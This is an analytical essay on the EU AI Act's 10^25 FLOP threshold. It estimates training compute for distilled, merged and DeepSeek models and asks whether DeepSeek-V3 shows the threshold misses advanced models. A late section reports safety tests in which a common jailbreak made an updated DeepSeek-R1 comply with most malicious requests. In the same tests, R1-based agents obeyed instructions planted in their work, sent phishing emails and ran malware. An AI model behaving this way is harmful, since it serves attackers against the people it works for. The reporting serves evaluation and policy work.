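Unlike distillation, compression keeps some of the original model's weights. NVIDIA made Llama-Nemotron Ultra by cutting Llama 3.1 405B down to 253 billion parameters and training it further. Because the smaller model retains weights from Meta's run, its total includes Llama's 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which puts it far over the line. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning used about 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, less than 1% of the compute that would make NVIDIA the provider. Two equally small and capable models made from the same large model can therefore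 fall on opposite sides of the line if one reuses the large model's weights and the other is trained only on its answers.

### Merged and combined models

Developers can also combine several sets of weights. The simplest method is to average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run. Other methods include merging models that specialise in different things and starting a mixture-of-experts model from several finished models.

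Under the Guidelines, the total for each of these includes the compute used to train all the weights that go into the combination. Erben and colleagues mostly agree for merged models, but they state explicitly that compute used to train a shared base counts only once. If a developer makes three specialised versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with another 5×10^23 FLOP, and merges them, counting the base once gives 4.8×10^24 FLOP. Adding up the three models' separate totals gives 1.14×10^25, which is over the line, but this counts DeepSeek's pre-training three times although it happened only once. The Act refers to the computation used for training, so the lower figure is surely right.

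The two approaches differ when finished models are used to build a larger one. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. The Guidelines would count the compute of all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, because the combined model mostly draws on capabilities that its parts already have.

| Combination | Guidelines (FLOP) | Erben and colleagues (FLOP) |
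|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints averaged within one run of 8×10^24 | 8×10^24 | 8×10^24 |
| Two unrelated models of 6×10^24 each, merged | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| Ten models of 9×10^24 each, used to start a mixture-of-experts model | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 if summed; 9×10^24 by their preferred rule |

The Commission's sum probably overstates what a combined model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that capabilities don't grow in proportion when developers merge independently trained models, and they worry that strict counting would discourage a useful technique. But their rule has a more serious weakness, because a developer could put ten times 9×10^24 FLOP into one model and remain below the line, as the last row shows. They acknowledge that companies could hide compute this way, but still recommend the rule as a practical default. They see no evidence that the practice would become common,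 and say that regulators may need to look again at adding up all the compute if it does. Under the Commission's approach, a provider can still contest the classification if its combined model is weaker than the total compute suggests.

Neither approach adds up the compute of models that remain separate. If a company runs two models trained with 6×10^24 FLOP each behind a router that sends each question to the better one, each model stays below the line because their weights have not been combined. Erben and colleagues accept this result because such a system rarely has abilities that none of its models has. A customer may still get better answers from the pair than from either model alone.

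## Models whose compute is too close or too uncertain to place

Even when the rules on what to count are clear, the total can be so close to 10^25 FLOP that a small error changes a model's classification. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, first released in April 2026, is the best example. The usual formula gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP for its pre-training, 3% below the line. For models such as GPT-4o, outsiders lack the inputs for any such formula and have to estimate compute from rumours, spending and test results.

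### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true total may be anywhere from 5.6×10^24 to 1.04×10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25, this range includes the 10^25 line, so no one can tell from the figure alone which side the model is on.

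The 30% margin exists because providers have to estimate compute before training is complete. A provider whose best estimate is 1.2×10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission and can't subtract the margin first. A provider whose best estimate is 9×10^24 only has to keep monitoring its compute, although the true total could be 1.17×10^25.

The Guidelines are less clear about an estimate just under the line. They tell providers to notify if the estimated value meets the threshold, but they also say notification may be required once a provider can foresee that crossing is "reasonably likely". If the best estimate is 9.7×10^24 FLOP and the error is equally likely to go either way, the chance of crossing is not far below half. The Guidelines don't specify what probability counts as "reasonably likely".

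The choice of method can also decide the result. The average gap of 1.4 times that Erben and colleagues found between hardware and parameter estimates has a standard deviation of 0.68, so a gap of two is not unusual. Take a model with a parameter estimate of 8.8×10^24 FLOP and a hardware estimate 1.4 times as high, at 1.23×10^25. The geometric mean that they recommend is the square root of the product:

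√(8.8 × 10^24 × 1.23 × 10^25) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's estimated compute is below the 10^25 FLOP line by one method, above it by the other, and just above it on average. When the two estimates differ by the typical amount, their geometric mean exceeds the line once the parameter-based estimate is above about 8.5×10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission did not adopt the averaging rule, so a provider needs to use only one estimation method. That is defensible because the hardware estimate can include work that the law leaves out. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. The Commission excludes this recomputation, but a provider that bases its utilisation figure on everything the chips did would count it and overstate the legal total.

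### Models with published inputs

Very few models with published inputs are hard to place above or below the line. The table gives pre-training compute by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token, except for gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI published chip hours but no token count.

| Model | Published inputs | Estimate (FLOP) | Change needed to reach the line |
|---|---|---|---|
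| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion active parameters, 32 trillion tokens | 2.5×10^24 | +301% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0×10^24 | +236% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100-hours | 1.5×10^24 to 4.5×10^24 | At least +120% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | +59% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | +59% |
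| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 7.9×10^24 | +27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 9.7×10^24 | +3% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion parameters, 9 trillion tokens | 1.8×10^25 | −46% |

The range for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, assumes 16-bit arithmetic and a utilisation of 20% to 60%. The exact percentage hardly matters, because even chips running at their full 16-bit peak for every hour would have fallen short:

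(2.1 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

To cross the 10^25 FLOP line in those hours, OpenAI would have had to use 8-bit arithmetic at about 67% of its peak rate. That is above the usual range and more than three times the percentage DeepSeek reached with V3. A low enough number of chip hours can therefore show that a model is below the line, even without a token count.

Apertus 70B, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and about the same amount of training text, so the formula gives the same result.

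Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is very probably below the line, though it is just inside the zone of doubt because 7.9×10^24 FLOP plus 30% is 1.03×10^25. The 30% margin allows for poor information, but Alibaba's parameter and token counts are reliable. Adding 6% for attention, the share that Erben and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 405B, gives about 8.3×10^24 FLOP. Post-training and private synthetic data would have to account for the other 1.7×10^24 needed to reach the line. At two operations per parameter per token, using that much compute on synthetic data would mean generating nearly 12 trillion tokens with a model of the same size.

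Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA released in June 2024, is above the 10^25 FLOP line even if the estimate of its compute is 30% too high. NVIDIA published the inputs to that estimate, so there is little doubt about the model's compute.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro before post-training

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two mixture-of-experts models, Flash and Pro. Its summary says that both were trained on "more than 32T" tokens, and the detailed sections give 32 trillion for Flash and 33 trillion for Pro. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The usual formula gives:

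6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

With the correct token count, Pro is 3×10^23 FLOP short of the 10^25 line, a gap that about one trillion more training tokens would have closed. Using 32 trillion tokens instead would give 9.4×10^24 FLOP and make the gap look twice as large.

Rounding in the published numbers can't bring the estimate up to 10^25 FLOP. If "49 billion" parameters means anything from 48.5 to 49.5 billion and "33 trillion" tokens means anything from 32.5 to 33.5 trillion, the formula gives between 9.5×10^24 and 9.9×10^24 FLOP. What the formula omits matters more than the rounding.

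The largest omission is attention, the comparison of each token with earlier ones. DeepSeek reduced the compute that attention needs by compressing the earlier text. About half of V4-Pro's 61 layers keep one entry for every four earlier tokens, and the others keep one for every 128. Every layer also compares each token with the latest 128 tokens, uncompressed. Training began with sequences of 4,096 tokens, in which a token has about 2,048 others before it on average. The average token is therefore compared with about 512 + 128 = 640 entries in a layer of the first kind and 16 + 128 = 144 in a layer of the second.

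For each entry, 128 attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison) handle 512 numbers each. They multiply and add once to compare the entry and once to use the result, which makes 128 × 512 × 4 = 262,144 operations. The backward pass triples this:

(30 × 640 + 31 × 144) × 262,144 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 FLOP per token

That is about 6% of the 2.9×10^11 operations that the active parameters need for each token. Over 33 trillion tokens, it adds 6×10^23 FLOP, twice the gap to the 10^25 line, and brings pre-training to 1.03×10^25 FLOP.

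This estimate is rough. DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and stopped tokens from attending to other documents, which reduces the number of comparisons when documents are short. It also lengthened the sequences in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and a million tokens, which increases the number of comparisons when documents are long. If documents were only about 1,000 tokens long throughout training, attention would add roughly 3%, almost exactly the size of the gap.

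Two smaller corrections partly cancel out. V4-Pro has the same extra module as DeepSeek-V3 for predicting one token further ahead. The module's additional layer and second use of the output table add roughly 3.5×10^23 FLOP. But the 49 billion active parameters probably include about 0.9 billion in the table that turns tokens into numbers. The model looks these up rather than multiplying them, so excluding them subtracts 1.8×10^23 FLOP.

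| Count for V4-Pro's pre-training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 9.7×10^24 |
| Formula without the lookup table | 9.5×10^24 |
| Formula plus attention at 4,096 tokens | 1.03×10^25 |
| Formula plus the extra prediction module | 1.01×10^25 |
| All three corrections | 1.05×10^25 |

V4-Pro's pre-training alone therefore more likely than not crossed the 10^25 line, although the usual formula puts it below.

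The Guidelines are little help in deciding whether a provider may ignore attention. Their short formula is only for some large dense models, and a footnote defines a "large" model as one whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of a million tokens, a twelfth is about 83,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares this number with a model's width, the number of values that represent each token in a layer. V4-Pro's width is 7,168, far below 83,000, so by that test attention would not be negligible at a million tokens.

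DeepSeek published no GPU-hours for V4-Pro, so outsiders can't check its FLOP count against hardware use the way they could for V3. A hardware total would also include training steps that were later abandoned. *DeepSeek-V4* describes sudden jumps in the training error, after which the developers went back to an earlier state of the model and continued from there. The abandoned steps used chip time but left nothing in the final parameters, so there is a good case for excluding them. V4-Pro is close enough to the line that even a 3% share of abandoned steps could make a hardware total misleading.

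### What post-training does to V4-Pro's status

If the compute estimate leaves out attention, V4-Pro's classification depends on whether post-training and other later work add 3×10^23 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, 2,048 H800 chips could perform that much computation in four and a half days. At a quarter of that speed, which is more realistic for reinforcement learning, they would need about two and a half weeks.

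DeepSeek's earlier models suggest very different amounts to add for post-training. Post-training took only 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, according to the figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At that share, V4-Pro would remain at 9.7×10^24. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts that model's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. V4's post-training largely follows the V3.2 procedure, and adding 10% would bring V4-Pro to 1.07×10^25.

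But V4's procedure differs from V3.2's in a way that affects the compute count. DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, training each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of these specialists into a single final model using on-policy distillation. In this stage, the final model writes an answer, the specialists calculate the probability of each possible next word at every point in it, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards theirs.

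Read literally, the Guidelines' exclusion for teacher models removes all of the specialists' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from V4-Pro's total. This leaves the final stage, in which each token takes two operations per active parameter to generate, six to train on, and two more for each specialist that assesses it.

The final stage would need about 610 billion tokens to bring V4-Pro up to the line if one specialist assessed each answer, or about 220 billion if ten specialists assessed every answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire reinforcement learning run can't have used more than about 210 billion tokens, so V4-Pro's final stage could be large by the standards of early 2025 and still leave the model below the line.

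Counting the specialists' training changes the result. DeepSeek used 41,000 GPU-hours for R1's post-training, which is at most about 5.7×10^22 FLOP at V3's pre-training speed. Ten specialists trained at that scale would add 5.7×10^23 FLOP, nearly twice the gap.

| Post-training added to the usual formula | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Same share as DeepSeek-V3 (0.2%) | 9.7×10^24 |
| Final distillation only, 200 billion tokens, one specialist per answer | 9.8×10^24 |
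| Ten specialists at R1's scale | 1.03×10^25 |
| 10% of pre-training, all counted | 1.07×10^25 |

The Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which is a good argument for including the specialists. They came from V4's base model, and DeepSeek trained them only to pass on what they had learned. But the exclusion for teachers is explicit, and a provider could reasonably rely on it until the Commission says otherwise. DeepSeek says it chose this design to avoid the loss of performance common when developers merge weights or train on all areas at once, and nothing suggests that it did so because of the EU's rules.

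Another of V4's training techniques falls under two conflicting rules. To score answers that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek had V4 judge its own answers during training, and it trained V4 to judge well. The Guidelines exclude the training of reward models, "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but they include any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The updates that trained V4 to judge fit both descriptions, because they trained a reward model and directly changed V4's own parameters.

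DeepSeek also kept developing V4-Pro after the April preview, and SemiAnalysis dates the full release to 13 August 2026. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) advertises "major Agent upgrades" and doesn't mention compute. If the full release came from the same pre-training run as the preview, any training behind those upgrades adds to the total, so V4-Pro could have been below the line in April and above it by August.

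V4-Flash is well below the 10^25 FLOP line. Its pre-training took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, and even if post-training took as much again, the total would be about half the line.

If V4-Pro is above the line, DeepSeek must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for systemic risk. The two-year grace period for older models wouldn't apply, because V4-Pro came out after August 2025 and has its own pre-training run. DeepSeek could still argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, citing its own estimate that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. When the Commission assesses such arguments, it also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the line, which would favour a model at 1.05×10^25 FLOP over one at 4×10^25.

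### Models with no published inputs

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. When a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, or the number of chips and training hours, Epoch calculates compute with one of two standard formulas. For other models, it infers the inputs from hardware reports, spending, comparisons with related models, or benchmark scores.

A hardware report can leave a wide range. Erben and colleagues repeat a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips. They put typical training times at two to four months and utilisation at 20% to 60%, and the Commission uses a peak speed of 3×10^14 FLOP per second for this chip. The two extremes are:

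25,000 × 60 days × 86,400 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.2 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

25,000 × 120 days × 86,400 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.6 ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Most of the range is above the line, and a middle case of 90 days at 40% gives 2.3×10^25 FLOP. But the number of chips alone isn't enough to rule out a total below 10^25.

Spending is even harder to convert into FLOP. Suppose a company is known to have paid 20 million dollars for time on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, this buys 1.4×10^25 FLOP if the chips rent for two dollars an hour, but 7.1×10^24 if they rent for four. An outsider's estimate could therefore fall on either side of the line depending on the company's cloud discount.

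An analyst can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores by using models with known compute to work out how scores rise with compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use the same relationship to look for under-reporting. The method assumes that the unknown model is about as efficient as the others, so it is least accurate for unusually efficient models. It would have overestimated DeepSeek-V3's compute by a wide margin.

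DeepSeek's own results show how much the choice of benchmark matters. V4-Pro took almost four times as much pre-training compute as V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the two before post-training:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual knowledge) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual knowledge) | 33.9 | 62.6 |

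The two models score almost the same on the first two tests but differ clearly on the knowledge tests. That difference may reflect total size more than compute, since V4-Pro also has more than five times as many parameters as Flash in which to store facts. After post-training, Flash comes close to Pro on reasoning tasks when it reasons for longer, so reasoning scores are an even poorer guide to training compute.

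Mistral Large 2, released by the French company Mistral in July 2024, is probably above the 10^25 FLOP line, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Anyone can download the model's 123 billion parameters, but Mistral didn't publish the number of training tokens. Epoch AI has estimated its training compute at about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on evidence about the company's chips, the likely increase over its previous model and a benchmark score. By the usual formula, that would take more than 28 trillion tokens, far more than the 15 to 18 trillion used to train Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The model would reach the line at 13.6 trillion tokens. Its compute would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP with 15 trillion tokens and 8.9×10^24 with 12 trillion.

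The training compute of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, is harder to determine because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. Epoch AI has estimated it at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP based on benchmark scores. That matches Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which scores about as well, so the estimate is roughly what GPT-4o would have needed if OpenAI had been no more efficient than Meta.

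Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. The true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about three of an estimate with the best grade, ten for the middle grade, and about thirty for the lowest. An estimate with the best grade can therefore place a model firmly on one side of the 10^25 FLOP line only if the estimate is below about 3.3×10^24 or above about 3×10^25. Mistral Large 2's estimate would be too close to the line even with the best grade, and GPT-4o's would be far enough away only with that grade. Errors of this size do occur, and Epoch AI's early estimate of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning was at least three times too high.

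Outsiders mostly have to judge the training compute of 2026's leading models by comparing their results with those of other models. Google hasn't published the training compute of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beats V4-Pro on knowledge tests and, by a small margin, on reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes its model's narrower knowledge, compared with leading closed models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, to "fewer total training FLOPs", but DeepSeek can't have known Google's total and must also have inferred this from results. If Google's methods are about as efficient as DeepSeek's, a model that beats V4-Pro probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It is reasonable to conclude this about Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nobody outside Google can test the assumption about efficiency. Anthropic has given only an upper limit, 10^26 FLOP, for most of its 2026 models.

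### Who has to settle the doubt

The provider has to resolve the uncertainty, and it normally can, because it knows its chips, its token count and its plans for post-training. Erben and colleagues describe how the estimate improves as a project advances. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows only the model's approximate size and the limit on its available chips. Small test runs two to six weeks before the start make the estimate more reliable. In the last days or weeks, when the developer commits its chips to the run, it can predict total compute with high confidence. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at that point.

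A plan for V4-Pro at that stage would have included 49 billion active parameters, about 33 trillion tokens and some compute for the specialists. DeepSeek could have calculated the compute for attention exactly from its own design. From these figures, it could have known before it started that the total would be very close to 10^25 FLOP.

A provider whose estimate is below the line has to keep tracking its compute but doesn't have to send the figure to anyone. Only providers that have crossed the line or expect to cross it automatically send the Commission a number. The Commission asks for two significant figures, so a total of 1.03×10^25 would appear in the provider's notice as 1.0×10^25, and the description of the method would matter more than the number.

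Regulators can check reported compute for inconsistencies, but only roughly. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both a hardware and a parameter estimate, and treating a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence of non-compliance. They accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Regulators could also work out chip hours from a provider's electricity use. These checks might expose a company that reported 5×10^24 FLOP for a run of 10^26, but they can't distinguish 9.7×10^24 from 1.03×10^25. The Commission would need the provider's detailed records to do that.

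Outsiders see even less, because providers send their notifications to the Commission and don't have to publish the compute figure. DeepSeek (2026) calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's own term, in its public technical documentation. The documentation lists the model's parameters, licence and types of training data, but not its token count or training compute.

Because V4 has an open-source licence, DeepSeek can claim the open-source exemption for V4-Pro if it concludes that the model is below the line. It then does not have to draw up the technical documentation, which includes training compute and would let the authorities check that conclusion. The Commission can still use its general power to request information, but it would first have to suspect that the model is close to the line.

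## Whether DeepSeek-V3 shows that the line misses advanced models

Critics of the 10^25 line usually cite DeepSeek-V3 as proof of under-inclusion, meaning that the rule fails to cover models that its purpose says it should cover. Their argument has four steps:

1. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.
2. DeepSeek trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP.
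3. A model with such capabilities carries the risks that lawmakers wanted to reduce.
4. The compute test therefore missed a model that it should have caught.

Every reliable count puts V3's training compute at less than half of the line. The other steps in the argument are less certain, though the European Commission came close to accepting all of it in spring 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

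### How good DeepSeek-V3 was at release

DeepSeek published the following scores with V3. Each is the percentage of correct answers, except the Codeforces score, which is the percentage of human competitors the model beat.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 71.6 |
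| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 49.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 51.6 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 23.8 |

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on all six tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three. Meta used more than 11 times as much compute for Llama as DeepSeek used for V3. Alibaba used more than twice as much as DeepSeek for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored below V3 on every test.

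The Act's wording also supports the critics. It compares a model with "the most advanced models", in the plural, so a model doesn't have to be the best to qualify. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were surely among the most advanced models of 2024, and V3 did about as well as both.

One objection is that DeepSeek chose the tests. Three of the six are in mathematics or competitive programming, where V3 was strongest. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 scored 24.9% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, compared with 28.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38.2% for GPT-4o.

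A model can also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or answer, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrased questions, so scores on tests from before 2024 may be too high. But memorised answers can't explain V3's lead on a Chinese mathematics contest held after the model's training data ended in July 2024. V3 scored 43.2%, compared with 13.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.8% for GPT-4o.

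### Why it was not the best model of its time

A more serious problem for the critics is that DeepSeek's table left out the strongest model then available. OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model, on 17 December 2024, shortly before V3 came out. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two, along with DeepSeek's own reasoning model R1, which followed in January 2025:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
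|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

OpenAI's o1 beat V3 on all six, and scored twice as high on the AIME contest. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The test conditions may therefore have differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

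Epoch AI gives o1 a capability score of 142.7, compared with 128 for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o and 130 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, V3 was about a year behind o1 if it was roughly level with the other three models.

Other outside measures put DeepSeek behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on test results from the firm Artificial Analysis, puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released 9.8 months earlier, the widest gap on the chart. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's table, where V3 easily beats GPT-4o, a newer model than Claude 3 Opus. The results probably differ because the tests reward different skills.

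The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested DeepSeek's models twice. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. But CAISI didn't test the original V3, and it used American models such as GPT-5 that came out months after R1, so the results are little evidence of where V3 stood in December 2024. The evaluation also had a political side, since the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

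CAISI's second evaluation is more useful here because it shows how a developer's choice of tests can flatter a model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had fixed its own list of tests in advance, put the model about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
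|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 71% |

The gap is six or seven points on the first two tests, which are public and well known, and more than 30 on the others. CAISI also converted all its results into a single rating, on which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that DeepSeek reported its scores honestly and that the choice of tests made V4-Pro look more advanced than it was. If the same was true of V3, its release scores overstated its progress by several months.

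Whether V3 matched "the most advanced models" therefore depends on how many models that phrase covers. V3 probably did if the phrase covers the best ten or so, but not if it covers only the best one, because o1 was better.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 is a better example

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, about five weeks after o1. It matched o1 in mathematics and was slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, but was well behind in factual recall. It also shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That ranking, from 24 January, corrects for length and formatting, which can win votes for a weaker answer, and doesn't depend on DeepSeek's choice of tests.

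R1 took barely more compute than V3, and the two count as one model under the Commission's Guidelines. A critic can therefore accept that V3 was behind o1 in December but argue that what is legally the same model had nearly caught up by late January.

Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving an existing base model through post-training that uses little compute, because capabilities would rise while total compute barely increased. They saw no signs of this in 2025. Yet DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 with 101,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, less than 4% of the amount used to train V3. Mathematics answers are easy to check automatically, which suits this kind of training, so other skills may not improve as much with so little compute.

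### Whether capable models are also dangerous ones

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to areas such as public health and security. Lawmakers therefore assumed a link between capability and danger, and a provider can't avoid the systemic-risk class just because nobody has shown that its model is harmful. DeepSeek's models also have reach, with downloads from model-sharing sites rising by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST.

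The assumption that a model's capabilities indicate its systemic risk is still open to question. Erben and colleagues call this relationship poorly understood, and a high score in a mathematics contest is little evidence that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

DeepSeek ran its own safety tests on V3 and R1. It wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on 28 topics, such as drug manufacturing, self-harm and discrimination, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was safe. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the results:

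| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | – |

The filter searches conversations for suspicious keywords and has V3 review those that contain them. DeepSeek runs the filter on its own service, but people who download the models have to build their own, so the unfiltered column applies to them unless they do. R1 was less safe than V3, although both started from the same base model. DeepSeek also acknowledges that attackers can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical.

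Outside testers found more serious weaknesses. Enkrypt AI, an American security firm, found that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful content, according to *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Those based on the updated R1 were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, the R1 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

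These tests mostly measure how readily a model complies, not how useful its help would be to a criminal. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as proof that a model lies outside the systemic-risk class, and by the same logic poor ones can't prove that it belongs there. The tests do show what Article 55 might change, since it would require DeepSeek to carry out adversarial testing and reduce the systemic risks it revealed.

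Hacking ability is closer to what the law is concerned with, and the evidence on it is less favourable to the critics. In the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. V4-Pro also did poorly on CAISI's hacking test in 2026. DeepSeek's models have come closest to the frontier in mathematics, which is probably a less dangerous skill than hacking.

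### How the comparison changes with time

Because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, V3 could have met the test for high-impact capabilities when it came out and stopped meeting it within a year, much as Llama 3.1 405B fell behind. By April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, the top score on Epoch AI's scale had reached 147, more than four points above o1. When the extra duties first applied in August 2025, V3 had been out for more than seven months, and even its successor V3.1 was behind GPT-5.

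DeepSeek didn't escape any duty by being below the line in December 2024, because the duties didn't yet apply to any provider. The critics' case is stronger if they treat V3 as a warning about later models rather than as an example of failed protection.

It is less clear whether a model's risk falls when better models appear. Erben and colleagues argue that it can, because society builds up defences, and newer models can help build them. For example, a newer model can find and repair a software flaw before someone uses an older model to exploit it. But this only helps people who have access to the newer model and use it in time.

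### What the line is for

Erben and colleagues ask whether the threshold should capture every model at a given level of capability, or only the first models to reach a new level, so that regulators learn "what is coming down the pipeline". The answer largely determines whether missing V3 was a mistake.

If the line is meant to cover every model at a given level of capability, it has to come down over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. By that standard, the line clearly missed V3, and Regnier's remark about DeepSeek also suggests this.

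If the aim is to find the few models at the frontier, the line has to rise as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues prefer this approach and recommend raising the line to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current line would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would leave regulators too little time for the important ones. Their projections of how many models would cross 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. Regnier also said in 2025 that large numbers of models were probably over the line. According to CSIS, lawmakers had expected only a handful of providers in the upper tier.

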